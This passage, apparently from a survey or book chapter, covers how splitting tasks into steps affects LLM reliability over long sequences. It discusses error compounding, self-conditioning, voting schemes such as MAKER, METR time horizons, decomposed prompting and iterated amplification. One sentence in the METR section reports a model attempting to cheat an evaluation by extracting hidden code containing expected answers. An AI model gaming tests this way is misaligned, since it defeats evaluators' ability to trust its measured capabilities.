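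Splitting also gets around a shortage of combined training examples when the instructions form a sequence. A model may rarely have trained on requests to translate a letter and summarise the result, but it has probably trained on many requests to do one or the other. Blended skills are harder to separate. A harness could ask one call for a valid deduction about sewing and another to add a metaphor, but the second call would still have to do several things at once, adding the metaphor while keeping the deduction intact and staying within one sentence.

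The benefit of splitting constraints across calls depends on how much of the text each constraint covers. If a report has different rules for each section, a harness can handle each section in a separate call with only the relevant rules, which should help smaller models most. But a word limit or a ban on a letter applies to the whole text. If one call writes the text and others revise it for one constraint each, a revision can undo an earlier one, for example by deleting a required keyword to save space. The last call's output has to meet every constraint, even if its prompt mentions only one.

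Software can reduce this risk by checking the text after each revision and sending it back if a constraint fails. Vasileva tried related methods without splitting the constraints into separate calls. Planning before writing made no difference. Asking the model to correct its answer, or taking the best of five attempts, let models handle only one or two more constraints.

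## What happens when many simple steps are run in sequence

Even if a model does every step of a plan well, a long plan gives it many chances to slip, and one mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose that the model gets each step right with the same probability $p$, that its errors are independent, and that it never notices and repairs one. It then completes $H$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^H$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives

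$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this the horizon length.

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | Steps with a 99% chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the 50% horizon, the number of steps a model can complete with 50% probability, is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that slow progress on short tests can hide fast growth in the length of tasks a model can complete. Still, to complete a million steps with 90% probability, a model can make only about one error in ten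 million steps.

### A running total

Sinha and colleagues found that real models' accuracy isn't constant, using a task that leaves nothing to plan or remember. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. In every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first word is "alarm" (88) and the second is "coach" (−31), the total is 88 after "alarm" and 57 after "coach".

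The researchers tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones.

If accuracy were constant, a 50% horizon of 15 steps would correspond to about 95.5% accuracy per step, well below what the model achieved on the first turn. Its accuracy must therefore have fallen during the run, and measurements for each turn confirm this. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong, so mistakes carried over from earlier turns don't explain the decline.

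Models stayed nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so the individual operations don't explain the drop in accuracy over long sequences. Accuracy fell slowly when models received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

To test whether accuracy fell because of the context's length or its content, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, although this drop almost disappeared in very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. When the history contained errors, accuracy at turn 100 was lower still, and it dropped further as more errors were added. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors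 self-conditioning, and it also occurred in the very large models.

### A distribution shift that the model produces itself

Looking up a number and adding it to a running total is as familiar a subtask at turn 100 as at turn 1. But the model responds to its whole context, which by turn 100 includes 99 of its own answers, some of them wrong. Instruction tuning uses examples of good responses, so a long record of bad ones is probably an unusual input. This is covariate shift, because the inputs change but the correct number to add does not depend on the earlier mistakes.

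Pretraining may make a model more likely to err when its context already contains errors. A web page with several faulty sums is more likely than most to contain another, so a model that predicts text well should assign a higher probability to another faulty sum. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model produces a likely continuation of its context, which after many errors is another error. The older term "exposure bias" describes a related problem, which arises because a model learns from text written by people but has to continue text it generated itself.

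A developer who tests each step separately will not see this shift, because every test begins with a clean context. When the steps run in sequence, a few chance errors are enough to start it.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read descriptions of failed runs on three benchmarks for AI agents and estimated that 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. The figures are rough because the researchers judged the cases by hand, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because it has no better method.

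A context can also cause problems when it contains no mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records without reasoning first. For each record, the model had to write the number of records processed so far, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. It also had to report any code that had appeared before.

In 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the model never got the count wrong. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record, which made the prompt about 14% longer at step 100. With this extra text, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the error rate for codes and sums was 0.58%, compared with 0.77% without it. A list of the codes seen so far, useful for spotting repeats, also disrupted the count in every run.

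In another test, Serval made one of the model's counts ten too high. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. This differs from self-conditioning because each later count was correct relative to the one before it. When Serval added a reminder of the true count to every following message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

In this task, the value that the model had to carry from step to step was vulnerable, but operations on the current record were hardly affected. Serval's main tests used one small model, so larger models may cope better with the same text.

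### Models that reason before answering

Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in the versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards success at the task rather than a likely continuation. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers.

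Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps still made more errors after a history of errors. Telling models to check their previous total before continuing gave mixed results, because the checks filled up the context and the models made mistakes in them too.

Reasoning also let models do more steps in one answer. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list that the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models could not manage more than six words. The table gives the results for four leading reasoning models of 2025. Its last column shows the constant error rate that would produce the same result under the horizon formula.

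| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Equivalent error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A model can add numbers in any order, so this test doesn't strictly require a sequence of steps. The researchers therefore repeated it with small matrices to multiply, where the order matters, and reasoning again made a large difference.

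Newer models still struggle with long sequences when the steps are harder. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score for chains of 13 stages was about a fifth of its score for short chains. Its score declined least when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. These stages are much more complicated than adding a number, so the result provides little evidence about simple steps, but it suggests that the harness affects how quickly performance declines.

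### A fresh context for each step

If the context causes the errors, a harness can avoid many of them by starting each step in a new context. To compute the next running total, the model needs only the dictionary, the last total and the next word. Sinha and colleagues tested a partial version of this by deleting all but the most recent turns from the context. The fewer turns they kept, the longer Gemma3 12B stayed accurate.

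A fresh context recreates the conditions under which a developer would test a single step, as Zhang and colleagues' idea of a "locally in-distribution" run requires. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes training a model to get a similar effect. Its hypothesis is that a model's earlier output can make it less reliable, even when that output is irrelevant to the current problem. If so, the same model with a short, summarised context can serve as its teacher.

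Deleting the context works only if the harness passes on everything that later steps need. Keeping a running total requires passing on only one number, but Serval's test for repeated codes sometimes required a code from 300 records earlier. A fresh context also doesn't correct a wrong total, because the next call has nothing to check it against.

Some of these drawbacks and benefits appeared in an earlier experiment with much shorter tasks. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used questions such as "Did LostAlone and Guster have the same number of members?" In their method, factored decomposition, a model lists subquestions, answers each in a separate context and then uses the results to answer the original question. They compared it with ordinary chain of thought and with a version in which the model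 wrote all the subquestions and answers in one context.

| Method | Accuracy | Change when the prompt contained a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | −3.6 points |

Splitting the question did not protect the model from misleading cues, such as a user's remark suggesting a wrong answer, when everything stayed in one context. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts did, presumably because those calls never received the cue. But it also lowered accuracy by about four points, which suggests that the model sometimes needed information from the rest of the question.

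Radhakrishnan and colleagues mainly studied whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and their questions took only a few steps. Their results therefore show how much isolation can reduce performance on short tasks, where errors have few steps over which to accumulate.

### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a far longer task in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks (at most 63 moves) but failed with more.

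MAKER uses a separate call for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, replies with the next move and the new position, which the harness passes to the next call. The model's error rate per step stayed roughly the same when the researchers added disks, as one would expect if each call faced the same small problem.

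An error rate of one in a thousand would still end most runs within 700 moves. MAKER therefore asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it has $k$ more votes than any other. To see how much this helps, suppose that each vote is independent and that there are only two possible answers, a right one with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $1-p$. If the right answer wins after the wrong one has received $n$ votes, that sequence of votes has probability

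$$p^{\,n+k}(1-p)^{n}.$$

Reversing every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^{\,n}(1-p)^{n+k}$. The first sequence is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever the value of $n$. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins the vote, and the probability of getting all $s$ steps right is

$$P = \left[1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right]^{-s}.$$

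With $p = 0.9$, the odds that a single vote is correct are 9 to 1. Each additional vote of lead required to win multiplies the odds that the winning answer is correct by nine, and the horizon grows by about the same factor.

| Lead required | Error rate per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | Success over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 10 | 7 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 730 | 506 | 0% |
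| 5 | 1 in 59,050 | 41,000 | 0% |
| 7 | 1 in 4.8 million | 3.3 million | 81% |
| 8 | 1 in 43 million | 30 million | 98% |

Reaching a lead of eight votes takes about ten votes per step on average, or ten million model calls for a million steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few additional votes per step.

GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on single moves that MAKER needed a lead of only three votes to choose each one. The system discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or had the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

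Voting depends on splitting the task into small pieces. If a model with 90% accuracy per step did ten steps in each call, it would get all ten right in only 35% of its answers, and the wrong answers would differ in many ways. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost of reaching a given reliability grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

### When voting doesn't help

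Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into steps themselves. They wrote the strategy into every prompt and decided what information each call would pass to the next. Their result is evidence, as they say, that a model can carry out a very long plan. The puzzle is also famous, and when the researchers did not provide a strategy, language models suggested this one most often. It is therefore hard to think of a subtask more likely to have appeared in training.

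The formula also requires the right answer to be the most likely one. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote that ends when one answer leads by eight selects the right answer less than 4% of the time, compared with 40% for a single call.

The votes for a step are also not necessarily independent. In MAKER's run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than expected by chance. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced these shared mistakes, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting. In the two published wrong answers for that step, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and took disk 14, instead of disk 2, to be on top. Both times it planned to move disk 13 onto that peg, which looks illegal, but it recorded different positions afterwards. This split the votes for one misreading between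 two answers, making it easier for the right answer to win.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle on which voting fails because the votes share the same mistakes. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two groups of $n$ pieces along a row by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. Pushkin and Abbé gave the models the best strategy and used a separate call for each move. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost always right on most moves, but once $n$ reached 12, which takes 168 moves, it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. More votes did not help because they tended to agree on the same wrong move, so the method failed beyond $n = 11$.

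A high average accuracy can hide a step that the model often gets wrong, as the coverage bound for single-step training implies. A model that is always right on 167 moves and wrong 60% of the time on one other move has an average accuracy of 99.6% across the 168 moves.

The difficult moves differed from model to model, so a vote among several models might avoid some shared mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé's own solution, LEAD, has the model predict the next eight moves when the first votes on a move disagree, since a wrong move may lead to a contradiction soon after. It then combines predictions that start from the current position and the one before. With LEAD, o4-mini solved puzzles up to $n = 13$.

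Keeping a model's earlier output in context can be useful when that output is correct, but it does harm when the output is wrong. GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles when it made several moves in each call, because a correct first move made its later moves more reliable.

Unfamiliar subtasks are likely to produce the same mistake across repeated samples because the model may consistently substitute a familiar task. When Farajidizaji and Raina asked a small model for an incorrect option, it gave the correct one 98% of the time. Voting would make this failure almost certain. LEAD would often miss it too, since it accepts a move when all the first votes agree, and 13 independent votes would all make this mistake 77% of the time. For subtasks like this, a developer has to change the step or use a different model.

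Votes can also contain the same mistake because they are based on the same context. Sinha and colleagues took a majority vote at each turn of the running-total task but kept the earlier turns in the context, and Gemma3 12B improved only slightly. The shared context is only one possible reason for the small improvement, since the task also differs from MAKER's in other ways.

Models can still succeed over long contexts, however. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a message into a short code, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. Voting on the basic operations made the process reliable. This is evidence that the $p^H$ decline can be avoided, though the algorithm again fixed the steps in advance.

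### How long tasks are in practice

Most work does not divide into equal steps, so counting steps is of limited use for measuring a task's length. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time instead. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed 50% of the time. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

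METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the horizon of leading models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. The simple horizon formula assumes that models never recover from mistakes. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps, repairing nine out of ten errors raises its horizon from 69 steps to about 693.

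By early 2026, the estimates were much higher but also less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) reported that its measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described such capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

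These horizons can't be converted into numbers of steps. MAKER's success on the 20-disk puzzle doesn't give GPT-4.1 mini a time horizon of 12 days, even though a person moving one disk per second would need about that long. A fixed rule determined each move in the puzzle, whereas someone doing METR's tasks usually has to work out what to do next.

METR's results also cast doubt on the assumption that long tasks fail through independent errors. Of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed every attempt at another third. If its errors were independent and occurred at a constant rate, it would have had some successes and some failures on most of these tasks. Repeated attempts would be of little use on the tasks it always failed.

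Work inside companies may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI systems can only complete much shorter tasks in real research than METR's benchmark suggests. It also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI agents do worse on messier ones.

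METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or model calls could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A harness that started every step with a fresh context would need a way to select which earlier attempts to include.

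## Whether splitting the task is itself a familiar task

In the longest successful runs, such as MAKER's on the Towers of Hanoi, people had already divided up the task. If a developer has a model split an unfamiliar task instead, at least one call has to deal with the whole task, including whatever makes it new.

### Where the novelty can return

Splitting a task involves choosing the subtasks, stating each one so that a separate call can answer it, and combining the answers. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" It splits this into three ordinary questions, which ask for the founding members, the capital of each, and the northernmost of those capitals. But the last answer is a city and the original question asks for a country, so another step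 is needed to get from Berlin to Germany.

Choosing subtasks is hard when the task doesn't indicate what they are. The question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is easy to answer once someone thinks to ask when Aristotle lived and when laptops first appeared, but it doesn't mention dates.

A subquestion also needs enough context to make sense alone. If a call contains only "How many field goals did they kick?", the model can't tell which match or team is meant. Adding the whole match report solves this, but then the model has to process a long and possibly unusual text again.

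The model may also have to combine the answers in a way that training never covered. In Sun and colleagues' polynomial problems, finding a method that joined the two practised skills was harder than using either skill alone.

### Splits that people wrote

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) reports some of the best-known early results on splitting. The method has two stages. In the first, the model is prompted with examples of how to split problems and then splits a new one. In the second, it is prompted with examples of solved subproblems and then solves the new subproblems one at a time, with its earlier answers included in the prompt.

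One task was to join the last letters of the words in a list. For "think, machine, learning", the model first lists "think", then "think, machine", then the full list. It then works out that "think, machine" gives "ke", and adds the "g" from "learning" to get "keg". The examples of solved subproblems used lists of only two or three words. The table shows the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on longer lists.

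| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

Each extra word lowered accuracy by an average of about 11% (relative) with chain of thought and about 3% with least-to-most prompting. With eight examples instead of two, chain of thought's accuracy on 12 words rose only to 38.4%, so prompt length doesn't explain the gap.

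The model split the lists perfectly. Most of its mistakes came from combining, as when it joined "dte" and "w" and got "dte". Adding one letter is simple, but the model also has to copy the existing string, which grows with the list, so combining again involved unfamiliar lengths.

Zhou and colleagues had even more success with SCAN, in which a model turns commands into actions. "Look thrice after jump", for example, means jump, look, look, look. On commands that required longer action sequences than those in SCAN's training set, accuracy was 99.7% with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain of thought. In seven of the 13 least-to-most errors, the model treated "after" as "and", so it combined correct parts in the wrong order.

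The researchers wrote eight example splits and 14 example translations for SCAN, and they chose the translations to cover the meaning of every kind of command. The subtasks were familiar relative to the prompt because people who knew the whole dataset had chosen its examples. This is a fair way to solve SCAN, but a developer with a new task doesn't have a list of everything the task might require.

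Splitting helped much less with the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, where the right split differs from problem to problem. When the model was given one two-step problem as an example, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 62.4% overall. It rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems with at least five steps but fell slightly on two-step problems. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every problem it had failed if a person wrote the split. This suggests that the split was harder for the model than the arithmetic. It doesn't mean that the model was close to solving these problems itself, because, as they acknowledge, someone who can split such a problem well has more or less solved it.

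Examples of how to split a task also worked poorly when the subject changed. Zhou and colleagues report that examples from mathematics did not teach models to split common-sense questions like the one about Aristotle.

### Choosing the next question after the last answer

In least-to-most prompting, the model usually lists all the subproblems in advance. In decomposed prompting, the method Khot and colleagues used for the letter task about herons, the model writes one subquestion at a time, after reading the answers to the earlier ones.

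"Decomposed Prompting" tested whether splitting the task would work for a new letter position. The prompts included examples of joining the first, fourth or last letters of words, and the test asked for the third letters. Decomposed prompting did better than chain of thought, even when the chain-of-thought examples spelled out the same procedure in a single prompt. At least part of the benefit therefore came from using separate prompts, each with its own examples, rather than from the steps alone.

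To reverse a list, the model splits it in half, reverses each half the same way and joins the reversed halves in the opposite order. It keeps halving until the pieces are short enough for ordinary chain of thought to handle reliably. The prompts showed lists of three to five words, and the method let a weak version of GPT-3 reverse longer lists, up to ten words, on which chain of thought failed. Although the lists reversed by chain of thought are short, the model still has to split all ten words in the first call and write all ten in the last.

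Another test used invented facts, so the model could not have memorised the answers. To find the awards won by films whose producers were born in 1910, for example, the model had to find the people, then their films, then the awards. When the questions combined familiar relations in new ways, chain of thought became less accurate and decomposed prompting slightly more accurate. Khot and colleagues attribute the small improvement to easier relations in those questions.

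People wrote the example splits here too. In tests that involved searching Wikipedia, Khot and colleagues tried smaller models for answering the subquestions but kept a GPT-3-sized model for splitting, because only models that large could reliably write splits in the required format. This suggests that splitting was less familiar to the smaller models than answering the subquestions, although they may have struggled with the format rather than with choosing subquestions.

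Example splits are most useful when a model has few examples of the compound task. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) reports that splits improved accuracy by several points in that case, but did not help, and sometimes hurt, once models had at least a few hundred examples. This supports using splits for new tasks, but it also means that gains on a benchmark with plenty of training data may be a poor guide to how much splits help on new tasks.

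### Whether skill at splitting transfers

If splitting is a general skill, a model that learns it on one subject should be able to use it on another. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) expected this in *Divide-or-Conquer?* because splitting often requires little knowledge. Anyone who understands "Who is older, Messi or Ronaldo?" can split it into two questions about age and a comparison, without knowing how old either player is.

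GPT-3.5 wrote up to three subquestions for each problem, and a smaller model, Vicuna-13B, was trained to imitate the splits that had led to correct answers. Other copies of Vicuna were trained to answer problems instead. The datasets were GSM8K and DROP, which asks questions about passages, such as how many field goals two football teams kicked. Scores are out of 100, and "other dataset" means that a model was trained on DROP and tested on GSM8K, or the reverse.

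| Writes the split | Answers | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | GPT-3.5 | 20.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 |
| Vicuna, untrained | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 |
| Vicuna, trained on other dataset | GPT-3.5 | 63.2 | 51.1 |
| Vicuna, trained on same dataset | GPT-3.5 | 67.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, untrained | 28.1 | 21.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained on other dataset | 11.3 | 8.0 |
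| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, trained on same dataset | 51.6 | 20.3 |

Wu, Bai and colleagues conclude that a model's skill at splitting questions transfers well to a new dataset, but its skill at answering them does not. When Vicuna was trained on one dataset and tested on another, its splits were nearly as useful as GPT-3.5's, but its answers were very poor. In one football example, Vicuna trained on mathematics sensibly asked how many field goals each team had kicked, while Vicuna without that training asked which teams were playing and who was ahead.

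The evidence for transfer is weaker when the comparison is with untrained Vicuna. Training Vicuna on the dataset used for testing improved its splits by about five points on GSM8K and 11 on DROP. Training it on the other dataset produced almost none of that gain on GSM8K and about a third of it on DROP. Most of the apparent transfer on GSM8K is therefore ability that Vicuna already had. The safest conclusion is that narrow training harmed splitting much less than it harmed answering. Some of the harm to answering may come from confusion about the format, since trained copies sometimes answered a subquestion instead of the main question.

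The quality of the split hardly seems to matter on GSM8K. Any split raised GPT-3.5's score from 20 to more than 60, perhaps because it led the model to write out intermediate steps. DROP is a better test of splitting, because the untrained model's splits barely helped there.

Han and Gardent (2025), in *Generating Complex Question Decompositions in the Face of Distribution Shifts*, write that models trained on labelled splits do best on familiar data but that this advantage collapses under distribution shift. This fits with how little of Vicuna's gain survived a change of dataset. Han and Gardent's approach needs only five labelled examples. Several small models generate candidate splits, and language models evaluate and rank them to produce training data for the new subject. This approach did better than prompting a model with examples, so training can improve the skill, but it requires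 data from the new subject.

### A correct split cannot supply a missing fact

Madhwal and colleagues gave every model a correct split, so the models didn't have to choose the subtasks themselves. They used 1,433 questions from six datasets, had a language model write or convert the splits, and checked every split by hand. Nine models then answered from memory in three ways: directly, with the whole split in one prompt, and with a separate call for each subquestion. The separate calls did not include the original question. The table shows results for six of the nine models, averaged over the six datasets, weighted equally. Changes are in percentage points.

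| Model | Direct accuracy | Change with split in one prompt | Change with separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9% | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.3% | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The gains varied widely between datasets. On Bamboogle, a set of two-part questions, separate calls raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 31.7% to 61.0%, but on HotpotQA they raised it by only 1.2 points.

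Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain nothing because they have already learned to do this reasoning themselves. GPT-5.1 ran with a medium amount of reasoning and could split the question before giving its "direct" answer, so size may not be the main reason. The prompts with the whole split also included examples that the direct prompts lacked, which may account for some of the smaller models' gains.

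The loss from separate calls is harder to explain, since every subquestion was part of a correct plan. The model may have needed clues from the original question, for example to tell which of two people with the same name a subquestion referred to. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that isolating subquestions lowered accuracy.

Splitting a question helps a model that knows the facts but does not connect them, though not one that doesn't know the facts. When the strongest models gave different answers directly and with the split, both answers were wrong in 67% of the cases that the researchers summarised. Sometimes a model answered the compound question correctly but got the intermediate facts wrong. Madhwal and colleagues think the model took a shortcut to the answer. If so, the compound question can be more familiar to the model than the questions it is split into.

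A mismatch between a model's direct answer and the answer it gets by splitting the question is still a useful warning. On Bamboogle, checking for a mismatch caught 90% of Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers, while asking the model whether it was sure caught 37%. The check doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake both ways.

The models that gain most from a good split are often the least able to write one. Madhwal and colleagues note that weaker models often struggle to do so, although a model with about 70 billion parameters wrote usable splits in most of the cases they checked. A larger model could write the splits for a smaller one. The strongest models presumably have less trouble writing splits, but they have little to gain from them on questions like these. They have more difficulty on longer tasks. For example, GPT-5.2 did worse on LongCoT's mathematics problems when it had to divide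 the work itself.

### Factored cognition

Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, have built plans on the idea that hard problems split into easy ones. Ought calls the general idea factored cognition and asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question, with help from up to 100 fast copies of oneself. Each copy also has 15 minutes. In the next version, each copy has 100 copies of its own. With these two layers of helpers, the group has 10,101 members and can do about 2,500 hours of thinking, although no member works for longer than 15 minutes.

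The copies work on small questions, mostly without knowing the larger purpose. This makes it possible to collect training data, because people can record what they do with a small question and a limited amount of text, while they can't easily record everything that goes into their judgment over several months. A model can learn to imitate the recorded steps, and software can then run the model many times. The steps would be in-distribution because people had produced examples of them, which is a stronger basis than assuming that simple steps are familiar. The plan depends on whether difficult thinking divides into such steps, which Ought presents as the question its project explores.

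### Training on the whole and the parts

Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed, makes a similar idea into a training method. It is meant for tasks that are too hard for a person to demonstrate or judge directly. A person who can't answer a question alone may be able to split it, have copies of the current model answer the parts, and combine the results. Training then teaches the model to give the combined answer by itself. The process has four parts, which run at the same time:

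1. A person splits sample questions, the model answers the subquestions, and the person combines the answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits and combines.
3. The second model takes the person's place and produces answers to many more questions.
4. The main model learns to answer those questions directly.

The training questions in all four parts come from a distribution that the designer chooses, so subquestions do not automatically become training questions. Christiano and colleagues say this distribution has to cover both the questions people care about and every subquestion that comes up along the way. If the designer chooses a distribution that does this, the subquestions are in-distribution by construction.

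One of their test tasks shows what this involves. A permutation $\sigma$ is a rule that rearranges up to 64 items, and the model has to say where an item $x$ ends up after $k$ applications of the rule, with $k$ from 2 to 63. The split roughly halves $k$:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

The model applies the rule 13 times by applying it six times, then six more times, then once. The software always supplies the correct result of a single application.

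If $k$ were drawn evenly from 2 to 63, only 2 in 62 training questions would, on average, use 2 or 3, even though every longer calculation eventually depends on those values. Christiano and colleagues instead first chose one of five ranges (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63) and then drew $k$ evenly from within it. Halving a number moves it down one range, so if the ranges are equally likely, every subquestion comes from a range that makes up a fifth of the training questions.

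The coverage factor of He and colleagues measures the benefit. A question with $k$ between 4 and 7 splits into two subquestions in which $k$ is 2 or 3. With even sampling, each of these values is 31 times as common in the subquestions as in training, so the factor is $2 \times 31 = 62$. With the five ranges, it is $2 \times 5 = 10$. If the model's average error on training questions is 0.1% and the splitting is perfect, the bound on the combined answer's error falls from 6.2% to 1%. For the largest values of $k$, the factor rises slightly, from about 8 to 10.

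This worked because the designers knew every possible subquestion in advance. For a question such as which of two transit systems a city should build, nobody knows what all the subquestions will be. A designer could record them as they come up and add them to the training questions, but the training distribution would then change whenever the method of splitting questions changed.

Even with a fixed set of questions, the rest of the training data changes as the main model improves. At first the main model answers at random, so the person can handle only the questions that need no help. The model learns those, which lets the person answer slightly harder ones, and so on. For the main model this is concept shift, because the target answer to the same question improves. For the model that imitates the person it is covariate shift, because it has to combine kinds of answers it has not received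 before. Christiano and colleagues therefore keep updating the imitator throughout training. In their experiments, they also made the problems larger whenever the main model reached 85% accuracy.

The method solved all five test tasks and was at worst modestly slower than training on the correct answers. Learning to split took between 6,000 and 24,000 examples per task, while learning to solve the tasks from correct answers took tens of millions. This supports the view that splitting can be easier to learn than solving. But a hand-written program supplied the splits, and the tasks were artificial, so the experiments don't test whether people can split realistic questions.

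Iterated amplification also uses splitting differently from a harness, which splits the task each time someone uses it, on the assumption that the parts will be familiar to the model. Iterated amplification splits questions during training so that the finished model can answer them whole. Its training questions therefore have to cover the compound questions as well as their parts.

### Tasks that may not split

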